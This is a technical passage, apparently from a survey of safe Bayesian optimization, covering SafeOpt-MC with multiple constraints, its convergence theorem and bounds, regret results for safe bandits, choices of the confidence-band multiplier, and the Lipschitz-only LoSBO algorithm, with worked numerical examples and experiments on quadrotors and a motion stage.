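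The maximizers depend only on f, by the same rule as before, and the expanders depend only on the constraints. A certified setting x is an expander if some uncertified setting x′ satisfies uᵢ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0 for at least one constraint i. One constraint is enough because the proof that the search makes progress requires the expanders to include every setting that could supply part of the evidence for certifying a new one.

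This loose test can waste trials. Suppose the upper bounds on torque are 1.4, 1.5 and 0.6 at settings 1, 2 and 3. None of these is high enough to certify setting 4, and since upper bounds never rise, SafeOpt-MC will never certify it. But if the upper bound on clearance at setting 3 is 1.8, setting 3 still counts as an expander, and SafeOpt-MC tries it whenever its interval is the widest.

The next trial goes to the expander or maximizer with the widest interval over all functions:

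xₜ = argmax over x in Gₜ ∪ Mₜ of the largest wᵢ(x), for i = 0, …, q

Index 0 stands for the objective, f. A setting can therefore be eligible because it might have the best f, but be chosen because its clearance is poorly known.

Separating performance from safety can also let the search reach more settings. When performance is the measure of safety, the search cannot cross a stretch of settings that perform poorly. SafeOpt-MC can cross it as long as the settings there satisfy the safety constraints.

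### How the guarantee changes

To reuse the original proof, Berkenkamp and colleagues treat all q + 1 functions as one function F(x, i), which returns f(x) for i = 0 and gᵢ(x) otherwise. A single GP then covers every pair of a setting and an index. Its kernel can link the functions, so that a reading of one also informs the others, or treat them as independent. The band multiplier becomes

β = B + 4σ √(γ₍q₊₁₎₍ₜ₋₁₎ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

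where σ describes the size of the noise, B bounds the RKHS norm of F, and the subscript of γ is the number of readings so far. With this β, the band holds for all settings, functions and trials at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so the user doesn't have to divide δ among the constraints. The band does get wider. If the functions are independent, their squared norms add up, so three functions with a norm of 2 each need a B of about 3.5.

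The theorem still promises whole-run safety, now for every constraint, and a final setting within ε of the best reachable one. The reachable set contains the settings that the search could certify on all constraints. The number of trials that suffices is the smallest t with

t / (β²·γ₍q₊₁₎ₜ) ≥ C·(|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1)/ε²

where |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of settings in the reachable set for ε = 0 and C depends only on the noise. With two constraints and three independent functions that share a kernel, γ is at least three times its single-function value. The formula then asks for at least three times as many trials, even though each trial returns three readings.

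### Functions in different units

The widest-interval rule compares widths in metres with widths in radians per second, and the numbers can differ greatly. *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (Zagorowska, König and colleagues, 2023) studies a precision motion stage. Its GP for position error has a prior standard deviation of 0.000006, and its GP for a vibration measure has one of 0.01. Without rescaling, the vibration interval starts about 1,700 times wider, and uncertainty about position error would have almost no effect on the choice of trials. This can't make a trial unsafe, since the widths play no part in certification, but the search would learn about the objective only incidentally.

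Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling the readings, or scaling the widths by the kernels' prior variances. Dividing a width by the prior standard deviation, rather than the variance, makes it unitless. The SafeOpt Python package scales automatically by default. The accuracy ε has the same scaling problem, because the theory uses one ε for all the functions.

### Hypothetical readings instead of a Lipschitz constant

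In their experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues used the version without L. With several constraints, its safe set is

Sₜ = S₀ together with all x in D that have ℓᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every constraint i

In their first quadrotor paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues test whether a setting x is an expander by adding a hypothetical noiseless reading at x to the data, with a value equal to the upper bound at x, and recomputing the GP. The setting is an expander if the new lower bound clears the threshold at some setting not yet certified as safe.

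In the earlier example with one trial at x = 0, the upper bound at x = 0.5 is 2.28. A hypothetical reading of 2.28 there would give x = 1 a predicted mean of 2.29 and a standard deviation of 0.36. The lower bound at x = 1 would rise from −0.80 to 1.57, so x = 0.5 is an expander. The real reading of 1.6 later raised that lower bound to only 0.20, which was still enough to classify x = 1 as safe.

*Efficient sample selection for safe learning* (Zagorowska, Balta and colleagues, 2022) requires the hypothetical readings to certify the new setting on every constraint. This avoids the wasted trials in the robot example, but it can overlook a setting that would supply only part of the evidence needed.

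The expander test is slow because each candidate needs its own updated GP and a new prediction at every uncertified setting. Berkenkamp and colleagues can skip many of these tests because the next trial is always the maximizer or expander with the widest confidence interval. Their program first finds the maximizer with the widest interval, then tests only the certified settings with wider intervals, from the widest down, and stops at the first expander. Usually few or no settings need testing. In their quadrotor experiments, a laptop chose each trial in well under a second.

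The grid remains a problem as the number of parameters grows. SafeOpt's *API Documentation* describes the exact algorithm as "very inefficient for large problems", and the library includes a heuristic version that searches with swarms of particles. In Zagorowska and colleagues' simulation with three controller gains, a complete run took 4 seconds on a grid of 10 settings, 14 seconds on 1,000 and 56 seconds on 2,500. Even the largest grid, if evenly spread, has fewer than 14 values per gain.

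Dropping L doesn't affect the safety proof, but it breaks the proof that the search explores the whole reachable set. The exploration proof uses L to show that knowing the values at a certified setting to within ε is enough to certify any neighbour the reachability rule allows. Without L, accurate values at one setting may not raise the lower bound at the next one above zero.

This version also uses the GP's current confidence intervals without intersecting them with earlier ones. The safe set can then shrink, although the exploration proof requires that it never shrink, but the algorithm can stop classifying a point as safe when later measurements contradict that classification.

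### The quadrotor experiments

Stenger and colleagues credit the first quadrotor study with introducing safe Bayesian optimization to control and robotics. The two gains set how strongly the vehicle reacted to its position error and its velocity. Each ranged from −0.6 to 0.1, and the search started at −0.4 for both. The threshold allowed performance slightly worse than that of the starting gains. (As printed, the formula has negative costs and would put the starting gains themselves below the threshold, which must be a sign error.)

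Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed the kernel's parameters before the flights, because fitting them to data that the algorithm selects can produce a confidence band that does not contain the true function. The first few of the 30 trials stayed close to the starting gains until the GP had established a safe region. The next trials spread widely to enlarge that region, and the last ones clustered around the best gains. None of the 30 trials was unsafe, but this was one run on one vehicle.

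The SafeOpt-MC paper repeated the one-metre move with a nonlinear controller that had two parameters, a damping ratio and a time constant, with smaller time constants giving a more aggressive response. The score was now the tracking error alone, with no penalty for tilting or rotating quickly. With a safety threshold only on this score, the algorithm certified settings with time constants as low as 0.3, compared with 0.9 at the start. Such low time constants mean high gains, which amplify measurement noise. The vehicle had a serious crash, and Berkenkamp and colleagues stopped the run.

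Dangerous gains also gave small tracking errors, so a better GP would not have fixed this. In the earlier experiment, the score penalized pitch, angular velocity and control input, so a threshold on the score served as a rough safety measure.

They then added a constraint that the angular velocity must not exceed 0.5 radians per second. The move is difficult to perform below about 0.4, so the margin was at most about 0.1, the same as the standard deviation they assumed for the noise. With their prior standard deviation of 0.25 and a band multiplier of 2, the GP would need about five readings at a setting with a margin of 0.1 to certify it as safe, or fewer with evidence from neighbouring settings.

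With both constraints, the search stopped expanding before it reached the dangerous region, and all of its trials were safe. It tested higher damping ratios, which allowed slightly smaller time constants and a faster response within the limit.

In a third experiment, the vehicle flew a circle with a radius of one metre at one metre per second. The constraints were a tracking error of at most 0.2 metres and the same limit on angular velocity, now around two axes. With the starting controller, the vehicle lagged behind the moving target and flew too small a circle. The tuned controller used a shorter time constant and followed the circle much better. Every trial again met the constraints. The paper also treats flying speed as a context, which let the vehicle go faster with retuned parameters.

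The paper gives the number of trials only for the first of these experiments. Together, the experiments show that the method works on real hardware with two parameters and well-chosen constraints, but they are too few to measure how often it fails.

### Four gains on a precision motion stage

Zagorowska, König and their co-authors applied the method to an industrial positioning system with four controller gains. The objective was the average position error after a movement. One constraint limited this error, and the other limited the strongest vibration in the velocity signal between 140 and 1,250 hertz. They used a band multiplier of 3.

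They compared SafeOpt on a grid with a grid-free version that looks for the widest maximizer and the widest expander with pattern search, which tests points around the current one and shortens its steps when none is better. They also ran the manufacturer's automatic tuner and GoOSE, which performs far fewer expander searches. The errors below are averages over ten positions on the stage, all on the same arbitrary scale.

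| Method | Trials | Running time (minutes) | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt on a grid | 50 (stopped early) | 253 | 136.7 |
| Grid-free SafeOpt | 100 | 37 | 23.3 |
| GoOSE | 100 | 18 | 31.7 |
| Automatic tuner | – | 2 | 52.6 |

Grid SafeOpt took about 10 seconds to choose a trial at the start and 20 minutes by the time the run was stopped, and the gains it found were worse than the automatic tuner's. Nearly all the time went into the expander search. The paper reports that removing the grid made the method almost seven times faster, but the grid version completed only half as many trials, so the speed-up per trial is closer to fourteen times. Some of that may come from a slow baseline, which, as described, tests every certified setting as an expander and doesn't use the shortcut from the first quadrotor paper.

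Grid-free SafeOpt had about a quarter less error than GoOSE, which the paper attributes to the wider search that expanders allow. However, pattern search is a local method and can miss the widest expander. How far the certified region spreads depends heavily on where the search starts. In a simulation with three gains, the final safe set covered 31% of the search space when the program drew 100 random points to choose a starting point, but 0.3% when it drew 700, because the denser sample put the starting point very close to the seed. Both runs returned the same gains.

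The paper doesn't report how many trials on the real stage broke a constraint, so its results are evidence about speed and precision but not about safety.

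## What the SafeOpt theorem guarantees

The experiments don't establish how often SafeOpt fails, so the main argument for its safety is a theorem that Sui and colleagues proved in their 2015 paper.

### Assumptions and claims

The theorem needs the following:

- The set D of allowed settings is finite.
- The seed S₀ contains at least one setting, and every setting in it is safe.
- The function f has an RKHS norm of at most B under the GP's kernel and never changes faster than the Lipschitz constant L allows. The user knows both B and L.
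- The noise in each reading averages zero, whatever happened in earlier trials, and never exceeds a fixed size.
- The band multiplier β is large enough for the confidence band to contain f at all settings and in all rounds with probability at least 1 − δ. The paper gives a formula for such a β in terms of B, δ and the information gain γ.

Let x̂ₜ be the setting with the highest lower bound in the safe set at round t, which is the one SafeOpt would report. Let f*_ε be the best value in the reachable set R̄_ε(S₀). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, both of these hold:

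f(xₜ) ≥ h for every t ≥ 1

f(x̂ₜ) ≥ f*_ε − ε for every t ≥ t*

Here t* is the smallest t that satisfies

t / (β²γ) ≥ C·(|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1)/ε², with C = 8/ln(1 + 1/σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the GP model, β and γ take their values at trial t, and |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of settings that the search could reach with ε = 0.

Both claims depend on the band containing f throughout the run. With probability at most δ, the band misses f somewhere, and the theorem then guarantees neither safety nor a good result, though the run may still be safe. The safety guarantee applies from the first trial and doesn't weaken as the run gets longer. If someone stops after 30 trials, it still holds, but the theorem doesn't yet guarantee the quality of the reported setting.

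### Why the theorem holds

The safety guarantee follows by induction. Suppose every setting in the current safe set is safe. A new setting x′ joins only if some x in the set has ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h. The true value f(x) is at least ℓ(x), and f can't fall by more than L·d(x, x′) from x to x′, so f(x′) is at least h. The seed is safe by assumption, so every later safe set is safe too.

The other half concerns how long a stage can last. Since G and M only lose members and the intervals only narrow while the safe set stays the same, no interval that SafeOpt tries is wider than the ones it tried earlier in the same stage. A trial at a setting with a wide interval also yields a lot of information, and the total information can't exceed γ. This limits the squared widths of all the intervals that SafeOpt tries:

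w₁² + w₂² + … + wₜ² ≤ C·β²·γ

After n trials in a stage, the latest width is no larger than any earlier one, so its square is at most C·β²·γ/n. So after C·β²·γ/ε² trials, every expander and maximizer has an interval no wider than ε.

At that point either the safe set grows or nothing reachable is left to add. Suppose the reachability operator would still add some x′. Then some certified setting x satisfies f(x) − ε − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h. The upper bound at x is at least f(x), so x is an expander. Its interval is no wider than ε, so its lower bound is at least f(x) − ε, which is enough to certify x′. In the six-setting example with ε = 0.25, setting 3 has a true value of 1.9. Once its interval is no wider than 0.25, its lower bound is at least 1.65, and a lower bound of 1 is enough to certify setting 4.

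Each stage except the last adds at least one setting to the safe set, which always stays within R̄₀(S₀). There are therefore at most |R̄₀(S₀)| such stages, plus a final one in which the safe set doesn't change. Multiplying this maximum number of stages by the length of the longest possible stage gives t*.

In the final stage, the best setting in the safe set is always a potential maximizer, because its upper bound is at least its true value and no lower bound in the set can exceed that value. Once its confidence interval is no wider than ε, its lower bound is within ε of its true value. The reported setting has a lower bound at least as high, so its true value is at most ε below the best setting's.

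### The bound in numbers

Take σ = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and 100 reachable settings, and hold β at 7 and γ at 10. Then C = 8/ln(101) = 1.73, and the longest possible stage is

1.73 × 49 × 10 / 0.01 ≈ 85,000 trials

With 101 stages, the bound is about 8.6 million trials. The synthetic experiment in the same paper ran for 100 trials. At five seconds a trial, as in the quadrotor flights, 8.6 million trials would take about 16 months of non-stop flying.

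Holding β and γ fixed also makes the bound look better than it is, because both grow with the number of trials. With a prior variance of 1, that many readings at a single setting provide more than 10 nats of information. If γ is 10 and δ is 0.1, the paper's formula for β gives a multiplier of about 1,000 by the hundredth trial.

Most of the theorem's 8.6 million trials come from the proof allowing each stage to use up the whole information gain again, as if the readings from earlier stages had been lost. With β = 7, about 196 trials at one setting narrow its interval to 0.1, even if no other setting provides any information. SafeOpt always tries the eligible setting with the widest interval, so it won't return to a setting whose interval is already that narrow while a wider one is eligible. A hundred settings therefore need fewer than 20,000 trials, less than 1/400 of the theorem's figure.

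So t* is of little use for planning an experiment, but it does prove that the search can't get stuck, a guarantee the greedy SAFE-UCB lacks. On a finite grid γ grows only logarithmically, so some t* exists for every ε. The formula also shows roughly what lengthens a search. Halving ε multiplies the bound by at least four, and so does halving the grid spacing in two dimensions, because the grid then has about four times as many reachable settings.

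In practice the stopping rule is more useful. Sui and colleagues show that once no expander or maximizer has an interval wider than ε, the function value at the reported setting is within ε of f*_ε, however few trials that took. Users can check the widths in the model during the run.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem guarantees a value within ε of the best setting SafeOpt can certify as safe, which may be worse than the global optimum. In the six-setting example with ε = 0.25, the benchmark is the 1.9 at setting 3, not the 1.95 at setting 5, so the reported value is guaranteed to be at least 1.65. The benchmark is close to the optimum here, but the gap can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the line continued with settings 6, 7 and 8, worth 2.95, 3.95 and 4.95. These values are consistent with L = 1 and all of them are safe, but SafeOpt could certify none of them, so the benchmark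 would still be 1.9.

A larger ε weakens the guarantee by lowering the benchmark and widening the allowed shortfall. At ε = 0.6, only the seed is reachable, so the guaranteed value is 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9, low enough that reporting setting 4 would satisfy the theorem.

The theorem doesn't guarantee safety if an assumption fails. The failure probability δ accounts only for unlucky noise, not for a value of B or L that is too small, a badly chosen kernel, or an unsafe seed. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that a wrong bound on the RKHS norm led to significant safety violations in numerical experiments. It concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice if that safety depends on a numerical bound on the norm. This is a fair criticism of how people use the theorem, but the theorem is sound. Anyone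 who calls a run "95% safe" because δ = 0.05 is assuming that B, L and the kernel are right.

The theorem bounds simple regret, the shortfall of the setting that SafeOpt reports at the end. It doesn't limit how much performance is lost during the search, when trials only have to stay above the threshold.

### Why cumulative regret is harder

When every trial counts, as it does for a patient receiving a real treatment, the better measure is cumulative regret:

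R_T = [f* − f(x₁)] + [f* − f(x₂)] + … + [f* − f(x_T)]

where f* is the benchmark value. Researchers call an algorithm "no-regret" if R_T/T goes to zero, so that the average trial eventually becomes as good as the benchmark. In the six-setting example, with setting 3 as the benchmark, each trial of setting 1 costs 1.3 and each trial of setting 4 costs 0.95. SafeOpt may try both many times, because it looks only at the width of their intervals.

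A user could run SafeOpt up to t* and then keep the reported setting. If F is the largest possible loss in one trial, the total loss against f*_ε is at most F·t* + ε·T. With a fixed ε, this bound grows in proportion to T. Since t* grows like 1/ε², the bound is smallest when ε shrinks like T^(−1/3), and it then grows roughly like T^(2/3), ignoring the slower growth of β and γ. GP-UCB without a safety restriction achieves roughly √T. Over a million trials, ignoring constants, the total loss would be 10,000 for SafeOpt and 1,000 for GP-UCB.

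GP-UCB gets its better rate from one inequality. It always tries the setting with the highest upper bound, so u(xₜ) is at least the upper bound at the best setting, which is at least f*. Hence

f* − f(xₜ) ≤ u(xₜ) − ℓ(xₜ) = w(xₜ)

A trial's loss can be large only if its confidence interval is wide, and the sum of squared widths is bounded, so this can't happen often. Adding up the losses over T trials gives R_T ≤ β√(C·T·γ).

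The inequality can fail when the algorithm may try only certified settings, because the best setting may not be certified yet and the algorithm then can't choose it, however high its upper bound. A trial at an expander can also have high regret even when its value is known quite precisely, because the algorithm tries it to learn whether a neighbour is safe. In the altered six-setting example, setting 1 is worth 1.2 and setting 0 is worth 2.1, and SafeOpt has to raise the lower bound at setting 1 to 1 before it can try setting 0. With a noise variance of 0.1 and β = 2, this takes about 10 readings, each with a regret of 0.9. If setting 1 were worth 1.02, it would take about 1,000. Setting 0 might then turn out to be worth only 0.1, and the search would have gained nothing from those readings.

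Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, argue that, in general, an algorithm seems to have to explore the entire reachable set if the safety function has no known structure, because it can't predict which region contains the best safe setting. The regret bounds that follow avoid this by assuming more about either the seed or the safety function.

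### A seed rich enough to learn the constraint at once

Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, derived what they describe as the first sublinear regret bounds for this problem. Their algorithm, SGP-UCB, uses separate functions for performance (f) and safety (g). For the first T′ trials, it picks settings at random from the safe seed. After that, it certifies as safe every setting where the GP's lower bound on g is at least h, and tries the certified setting with the highest upper bound on f.

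The length of the first phase is chosen so that the best setting is certified by the end of it. The benchmark is the best setting with g(x) ≥ h + ε, anywhere in D. Such a setting passes the test once βσ_g(x) ≤ ε/2, where σ_g is the standard deviation of the GP for g, because its lower bound is then at most ε below its true value. From then on the best setting always competes, and the GP-UCB inequality applies again. The bound is

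R_T ≤ F·T′ + β√(C·T·γ)

and it holds with probability at least 1 − 3δ for large enough T. If g belongs to a family with finitely many features, such as linear or polynomial functions, T′ is 8σ²β²/(c·ε²), or a term that depends on δ if that is larger. The number c describes how well random trials from the seed cover all the independent ways in which g can vary. It has to be positive. Since T′ grows only as fast as β², the total grows roughly like √T for smooth kernels.

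Unlike SafeOpt's theorem, this one assumes that f and g are random draws from known GPs, so the probability covers the draw of the functions as well as the noise. It also doesn't require the user to supply a Lipschitz constant or a bound on the RKHS norm, and its benchmark doesn't depend on what the search can reach step by step. In the six-setting example with f as its own safety function and ε = 0.25, the benchmark would be setting 5.

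In exchange, the user has to supply a rich seed. A linear constraint in two parameters, g(x) = a·x₁ + b·x₂, has two unknown coefficients, so two safe settings that aren't multiples of each other are enough to learn g everywhere, including beyond an unsafe gap. A cubic polynomial in two parameters needs 10 independent settings. The bell-shaped kernel of the earlier examples needs a much richer seed, since even unlimited trials at x = 0 would leave a standard deviation of 0.80 at x = 1 and almost 1 at x = 3. For this kernel, Amani and colleagues require a number of seeds that grows like (d + ln(T/ε))^d, where d is the number of parameters. With two parameters, 500 trials and ε = 0.01, that is about 160 before any constant factor.

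Their experiments don't test the theorem, because they used exactly those numbers on a set of only 100 settings. The prescribed first phase would also have taken more than 70,000 trials, so they ended it once the safe set had stopped growing for 20 trials, or after 100 trials at most. Averaged over 30 runs, SGP-UCB had less regret than SafeOpt-MC and StageOpt when the seed was large. StageOpt did well by comparison with a medium seed, and SGP-UCB did poorly with a small one. A version without the first phase had almost the same regret on every trial, because it never expanded the safe set properly.

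The comparison somewhat disadvantages SafeOpt-MC and StageOpt because both certified settings with a Lipschitz constant, as in their theorems, whereas their inventors used only the GP's lower bounds in their experiments. Amani and colleagues acknowledge this and add that loose constants affect the guarantees of all these algorithms, including their own.

### A variable that only makes things less safe

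Losalka and Scarlett keep the step-by-step expansion but assume that g increases monotonically with one variable, s, which runs from 0 to 1. A setting is a pair (s, x). Their main example is a drug trial in which s is the dose of one drug, x is the dose of another, g is toxicity and f is the benefit. Toxicity rises with the dose, while the benefit may peak and then fall. A setting is safe here if g(s, x) ≤ h, the reverse of the earlier convention.

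The M-SafeOpt algorithm also assumes that the dose s = 0 is safe for every x and that f and g have known bounds on their RKHS norms. Per unit of s, f must rise by at most L_f and g by at least L′. For every x, the safe doses then form one unbroken range starting at zero. No safe region is cut off from the seed, so the benchmark is the best safe setting overall.

Monotonicity also repairs the inequality that expansion breaks. For a given x, let s be the highest dose that the algorithm can certify. The upper bound on g there equals h, so the lower bound is h minus the width of the interval, w_g. Because g rises by at least L′ per unit, the true limit is at most w_g/L′ further on. Over that distance f can rise by at most

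(L_f/L′)·w_g

With L′ = 0.5, L_f = 2 and a width of 0.1, raising the dose further could improve f by at most 0.4. M-SafeOpt expands at x only if that possible gain, added to the upper bound on f, exceeds the best lower bound so far. It drops x if no dose at x could be the best. A poor edge setting can therefore use many trials only while its intervals are wide, and the information gain limits how long they stay wide.

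With probability at least 1 − δ, the cumulative regret is at most of the order of

(1 + L_f/L′)·(β_f√(T·γ_f) + β_g√(T·γ_g))

where the subscripts mark the multiplier and information gain for each function. This is the GP-UCB rate, so under these assumptions the safety requirement costs a constant factor and doesn't slow the rate. For the squared-exponential kernel, γ grows like a power of ln T and the regret is close to √T. Rougher kernels of the Matérn family need either enough smoothness for the number of parameters or a tighter confidence band than the usual one.

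Losalka and Scarlett also prove the same rate for finding the best s for every x, such as the best dose for each age group. Their earlier algorithm, in *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022), handles only the case where one monotone function measures both performance and safety. In that case the best safe value lies on the safety boundary, so the algorithm needs no separate search for the maximum.

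In a simulated study of two drugs, M-SafeOpt tried no unsafe dose in 80 trials, and its average loss per trial kept falling. SafeOpt-MC and a purely exploratory method kept trying poor doses, although both identified the best dose for each x well. That fits the theory, since SafeOpt-MC's guarantee covers only the setting the algorithm reports. On a simulated pendulum with noisy readings, M-SafeOpt and SafeOpt-MC performed about equally well.

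The test conditions favour M-SafeOpt, which received L_f and L′ computed from the true functions and, except in the pendulum problem, noiseless readings. The tests fixed the multiplier at 3 and fitted the kernel's parameters during the run, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. The assumption that toxicity increases with dose is reasonable for many drugs, but for the gains of a flight controller there may be no variable whose increase reliably makes every setting less safe.

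### Lower limits and newer results

Losalka and Scarlett also argue that limits on growth like L_f and L′ are necessary for a regret bound. Suppose there is only one x, and toxicity levels off at η below the safety limit h before crossing it. Telling h − η from h + η takes on the order of 1/η² noisy readings. If the benefit keeps rising with the dose, every trial adds a fixed amount of regret until the search locates the crossing. Since η can be arbitrarily small, no single bound can cover all such functions. If f could jump, even a tiny error in locating the boundary would add a fixed amount of regret.

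This is a sketch for their problem, not a formal lower bound. However, SafeOpt also needs about 1/η² readings to certify a neighbour that passes the test by a margin of η. The dependence of t* on 1/ε² is therefore realistic, unlike its very large constant.

Guarantees for simpler bandit problems also depend on what is known to be safe at the start. For a finite number of separate options, *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) splits the regret bound into a "bandit complexity" and a "safety complexity". The second term grows with the difference in loss between a strictly safe strategy and the best one, because the algorithm has to fall back on the safe strategy while it learns the constraints.

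*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) begins with a linear bandit, where the goal is sublinear regret with a safe policy in every round, again starting from a policy known to be safe. Its definition of safety is weaker than SafeOpt's whole-run safety. A policy is a random choice among actions, and only its expected outcome has to clear the threshold, so an individual action may fall below it.

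*Safety by Design* (2026) treats continuous actions that depend on a context. Its constraint is stricter because it applies to the actual cost, including noise, so an average cost just within the limit isn't enough. Like M-SafeOpt, the paper relies on a zero action that is always safe and a function that strictly increases with the action. Together, these give the learner a small safe interval before it has any data.

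## The width of the confidence band

Every guarantee so far depends on the band multiplier β. If β is too small, SafeOpt certifies unsafe settings as safe, and if it is too large, SafeOpt certifies so few settings that the search stays at the seed.

### Three formulas for the multiplier

One inequality explains most of what a multiplier has to cover. Whatever the noise turns out to be, the error of the GP's mean satisfies

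|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ (B + N/√λ)·σ(x)

where N² = εᵀK(K + λI)⁻¹ε is a weighted size of all the noise so far, collected in the vector ε. B covers the roughness of the function, and N/√λ covers the noise. To turn this into a band, someone has to find a number that N stays below in every round with probability at least 1 − δ.

The oldest formula comes from Srinivas and colleagues and is the one that the SafeOpt theorem relied on:

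β = √(2B² + 300·γ·ln³(t/δ))

With γ = 10, t = 1000 and δ = 0.1, the second term under the root is about 2.3 million and β is about 1,531, so B has little effect on it. If the noise variance is 0.01 and a setting's true value is 1.5 above the threshold, SafeOpt would need more than 10,000 readings of that setting to certify it with this β. *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017) calls this bound "quite loose".

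Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved a much smaller one:

β = B + R·√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

R is the noise scale, and the noise must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. As written, the formula requires λ ≥ 1, but rescaling the kernel extends it to smaller values and replaces R with R/√λ. With B = 2, R = √λ = 0.1, γ = 10 and δ = 0.1, the multiplier is then 7.2. The multiplier in the SafeOpt-MC theorem has the same form with a larger constant.

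The remaining difficulty is γ, the most information that any set of trials could have provided, which is awkward to compute. The third formula replaces it with the information from the trials that the algorithm actually ran:

β = B + (R/√λ)·√(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

Half the log-determinant is the information from those trials. If it equals 10 and the other numbers stay the same, β = 2 + √(20 + 4.6) ≈ 7.0. The reduction in β is larger when trials repeat the same settings, as SafeOpt's often do. With λ = 0.01, ten readings of one setting provide 3.5 nats, while ten readings of settings far apart provide 23. For the repeated readings, the third formula gives 5.4 and the second gives 9.3, because the second must also cover the spread-out case. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) states more generally that bounds computed from the observed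 data are typically less conservative than bounds based on information gain.

According to Fiedler and colleagues, the log-determinant formula follows from Abbasi-Yadkori's 2013 doctoral thesis, but few people in machine learning used it, and *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) rediscovered it. In a preprint of their paper, they print the formula once with the log-determinant doubled, then equate it with the correct, undoubled version. Anyone who copied the misprint would get 8.7 instead of 7.0, which would make the band wider than necessary but not unsafe.

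### What happens with a multiplier of 2

Published implementations did not use these formulas. Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2 in their quadrotor work, the GoSafe experiments used 3, and a later paper used 4. In *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) say practitioners replaced the older bounds with heuristics because the bounds were too conservative to be useful.

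Fiedler and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this substitution. They first tested the band alone, using 100 random functions on the interval from −2 to 2, each with an RKHS norm of 10 under a squared-exponential kernel with a length-scale of about 0.14. For each function they generated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings, fitted a GP with the correct kernel, and checked whether a band with β = 2 contained the whole function. On average it failed for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the band must have failed almost always for some functions and rarely for others. As they describe it, the readings covered only the interval from 0 to 1, so some of the failures probably occurred where the GP had no data.

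They then ran SafeOpt itself. They set the threshold for each function to its mean minus 0.2 standard deviations, which made part of the interval unsafe. They computed L from the true function and added 10%. Each run had 20 trials, and each version of the algorithm had 10,000 runs per function. They tested SafeOpt with β = 2 and with the log-determinant multiplier at δ = 0.01, a combination they call Real-β-SafeOpt, for which they tried different values of B.

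| Version | Runs not started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.8% |
| Computed β, B = 2.5 (too small) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.8% |
| Computed β, B = 10 (true norm) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Computed β, B = 20 (too large) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |

Final performance is how far the setting with the best predicted value gets from the threshold (0%) to the true maximum (100%).

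For the worst of the 100 functions, β = 2 led to an unsafe trial in 2,862 of the 10,000 runs. The true norm led to none, and an assumed norm of 2.5 led to unsafe trials in 1,338 runs, although δ allows only 100. Averaged over all the functions, the rate for B = 2.5 is below 1%, but the guarantee is still not met because it has to hold for each function separately.

With well-scaled readings, β = 2 might fail less often than it did in this test, where the GP's prior standard deviation was 1 but a function with a norm of 10 could reach values as high as 10. However, the test also used the correct kernel and L, which engineers seldom have on real hardware. When the GP's length-scale was four times too long, unsafe trials occurred even with the computed multiplier.

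### Why the norm is so hard to bound

Judging by the table, the computed multiplier seems the best choice if B, the bound on the RKHS norm, is known. But Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing the RKHS norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into a value for B.

One way to bound the norm uses the function's values at finitely many settings. If v is the vector of these values and K is the kernel matrix for the settings, the squared norm is at least vᵀK⁻¹v. The earlier figure of 4.1 for a function that falls from +1 to −1 over half a unit comes from this formula. Adding settings can only raise the result, but it remains a lower bound, and safety requires an upper one. The formula also needs exact values, while the search has only noisy ones.

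For kernels that depend only on the distance between settings, the norm is also a weighted sum over the frequencies in the function. High frequencies get heavy weights, which makes the norm hard to judge by intuition. Under the kernel from the earlier example, a long ripple that repeats every 1.3 units has roughly 120 times the norm of an equally high ripple that repeats every 3.1 units. To bound the norm, an engineer would have to limit the height of ripples at every frequency, including ripples too small to detect through the noise.

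Trying the machine first and fitting B afterwards isn't allowed either, because the safety requirement applies from the first trial.

Setting B too high keeps the trials safe but can stop the search. The earlier example has one reading of 1.5 at x = 0, a threshold of 0 and noise variance 0.1. With B = 2, R = √0.1 and δ = 0.1, the computed multiplier is 4.65. The lower bound at x = 0 is then −0.04, so SafeOpt can't certify even the setting it has tried, whereas β = 2 certified both x = 0 and x = 0.5. After 100 readings averaging 1.5, SafeOpt can certify settings up to about 0.27 away. With B = 20, that distance falls below 0.06, so on a grid with a spacing of 0.1 the search never leaves the seed. This is probably why 68% of runs didn't start when B was 20, only twice the true norm.

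Two papers propose ways to learn the norm during the search. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates it from the data and treats it as a local quantity, so the search can move faster where the function is smooth. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves a safety theorem for the resulting algorithm. However, *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, which shares authors with both, notes that such guarantees hold on average over random functions rather than for each fixed function. A few readings from a smooth region around the seed also give little information about how rough the function is elsewhere.

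### LoSBO, or safety without the norm

Fiedler and colleagues conclude that safety shouldn't depend on B at all. Their algorithm, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization), keeps SafeOpt's expanders, maximizers and widest-interval rule but certifies settings without the GP. It needs a Lipschitz constant L and a number E that the noise in a reading never exceeds. After a reading y at setting x, it adds to the safe set every x′ with

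y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

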